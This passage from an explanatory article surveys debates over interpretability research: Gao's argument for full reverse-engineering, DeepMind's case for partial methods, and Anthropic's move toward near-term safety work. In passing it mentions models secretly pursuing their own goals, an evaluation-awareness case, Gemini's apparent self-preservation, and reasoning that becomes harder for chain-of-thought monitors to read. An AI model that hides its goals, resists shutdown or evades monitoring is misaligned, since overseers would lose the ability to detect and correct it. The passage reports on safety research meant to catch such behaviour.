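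Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives little information, and a person can spend a long time testing the wrong assumptions. A debugger shows much more of the program's state at once, so it can reveal mistakes the person hadn't thought to look for. Gao expects this wider view to matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were secretly pursuing its own goals.

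Gao also argues that a deep understanding of networks is more likely to remain useful when future systems differ from current ones. In Gao's view, researchers can already measure progress in ambitious research by checking whether circuits become simpler while still passing strict ablation tests. Gao's evidence includes OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, whose circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar prediction error. DeepMind's team replies that complete explanations of large models still seem far away and that partial understanding has already been useful.

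The evaluation awareness case and the workspace study support DeepMind's position, because neither required a complete account of Claude. But in both, researchers could recognise the important concept when they saw it. Gao's argument is about explanations nobody has thought of, and success with familiar concepts is weak evidence that partial methods would find them.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how they interact, but over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that the company now needs interpretability to investigate misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will affect later models.

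Written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how models reach their decisions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, fewer cases will be as easy to resolve as Gemini's apparent self-preservation, and monitors will have to rely more on activations. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models reason and generalise.
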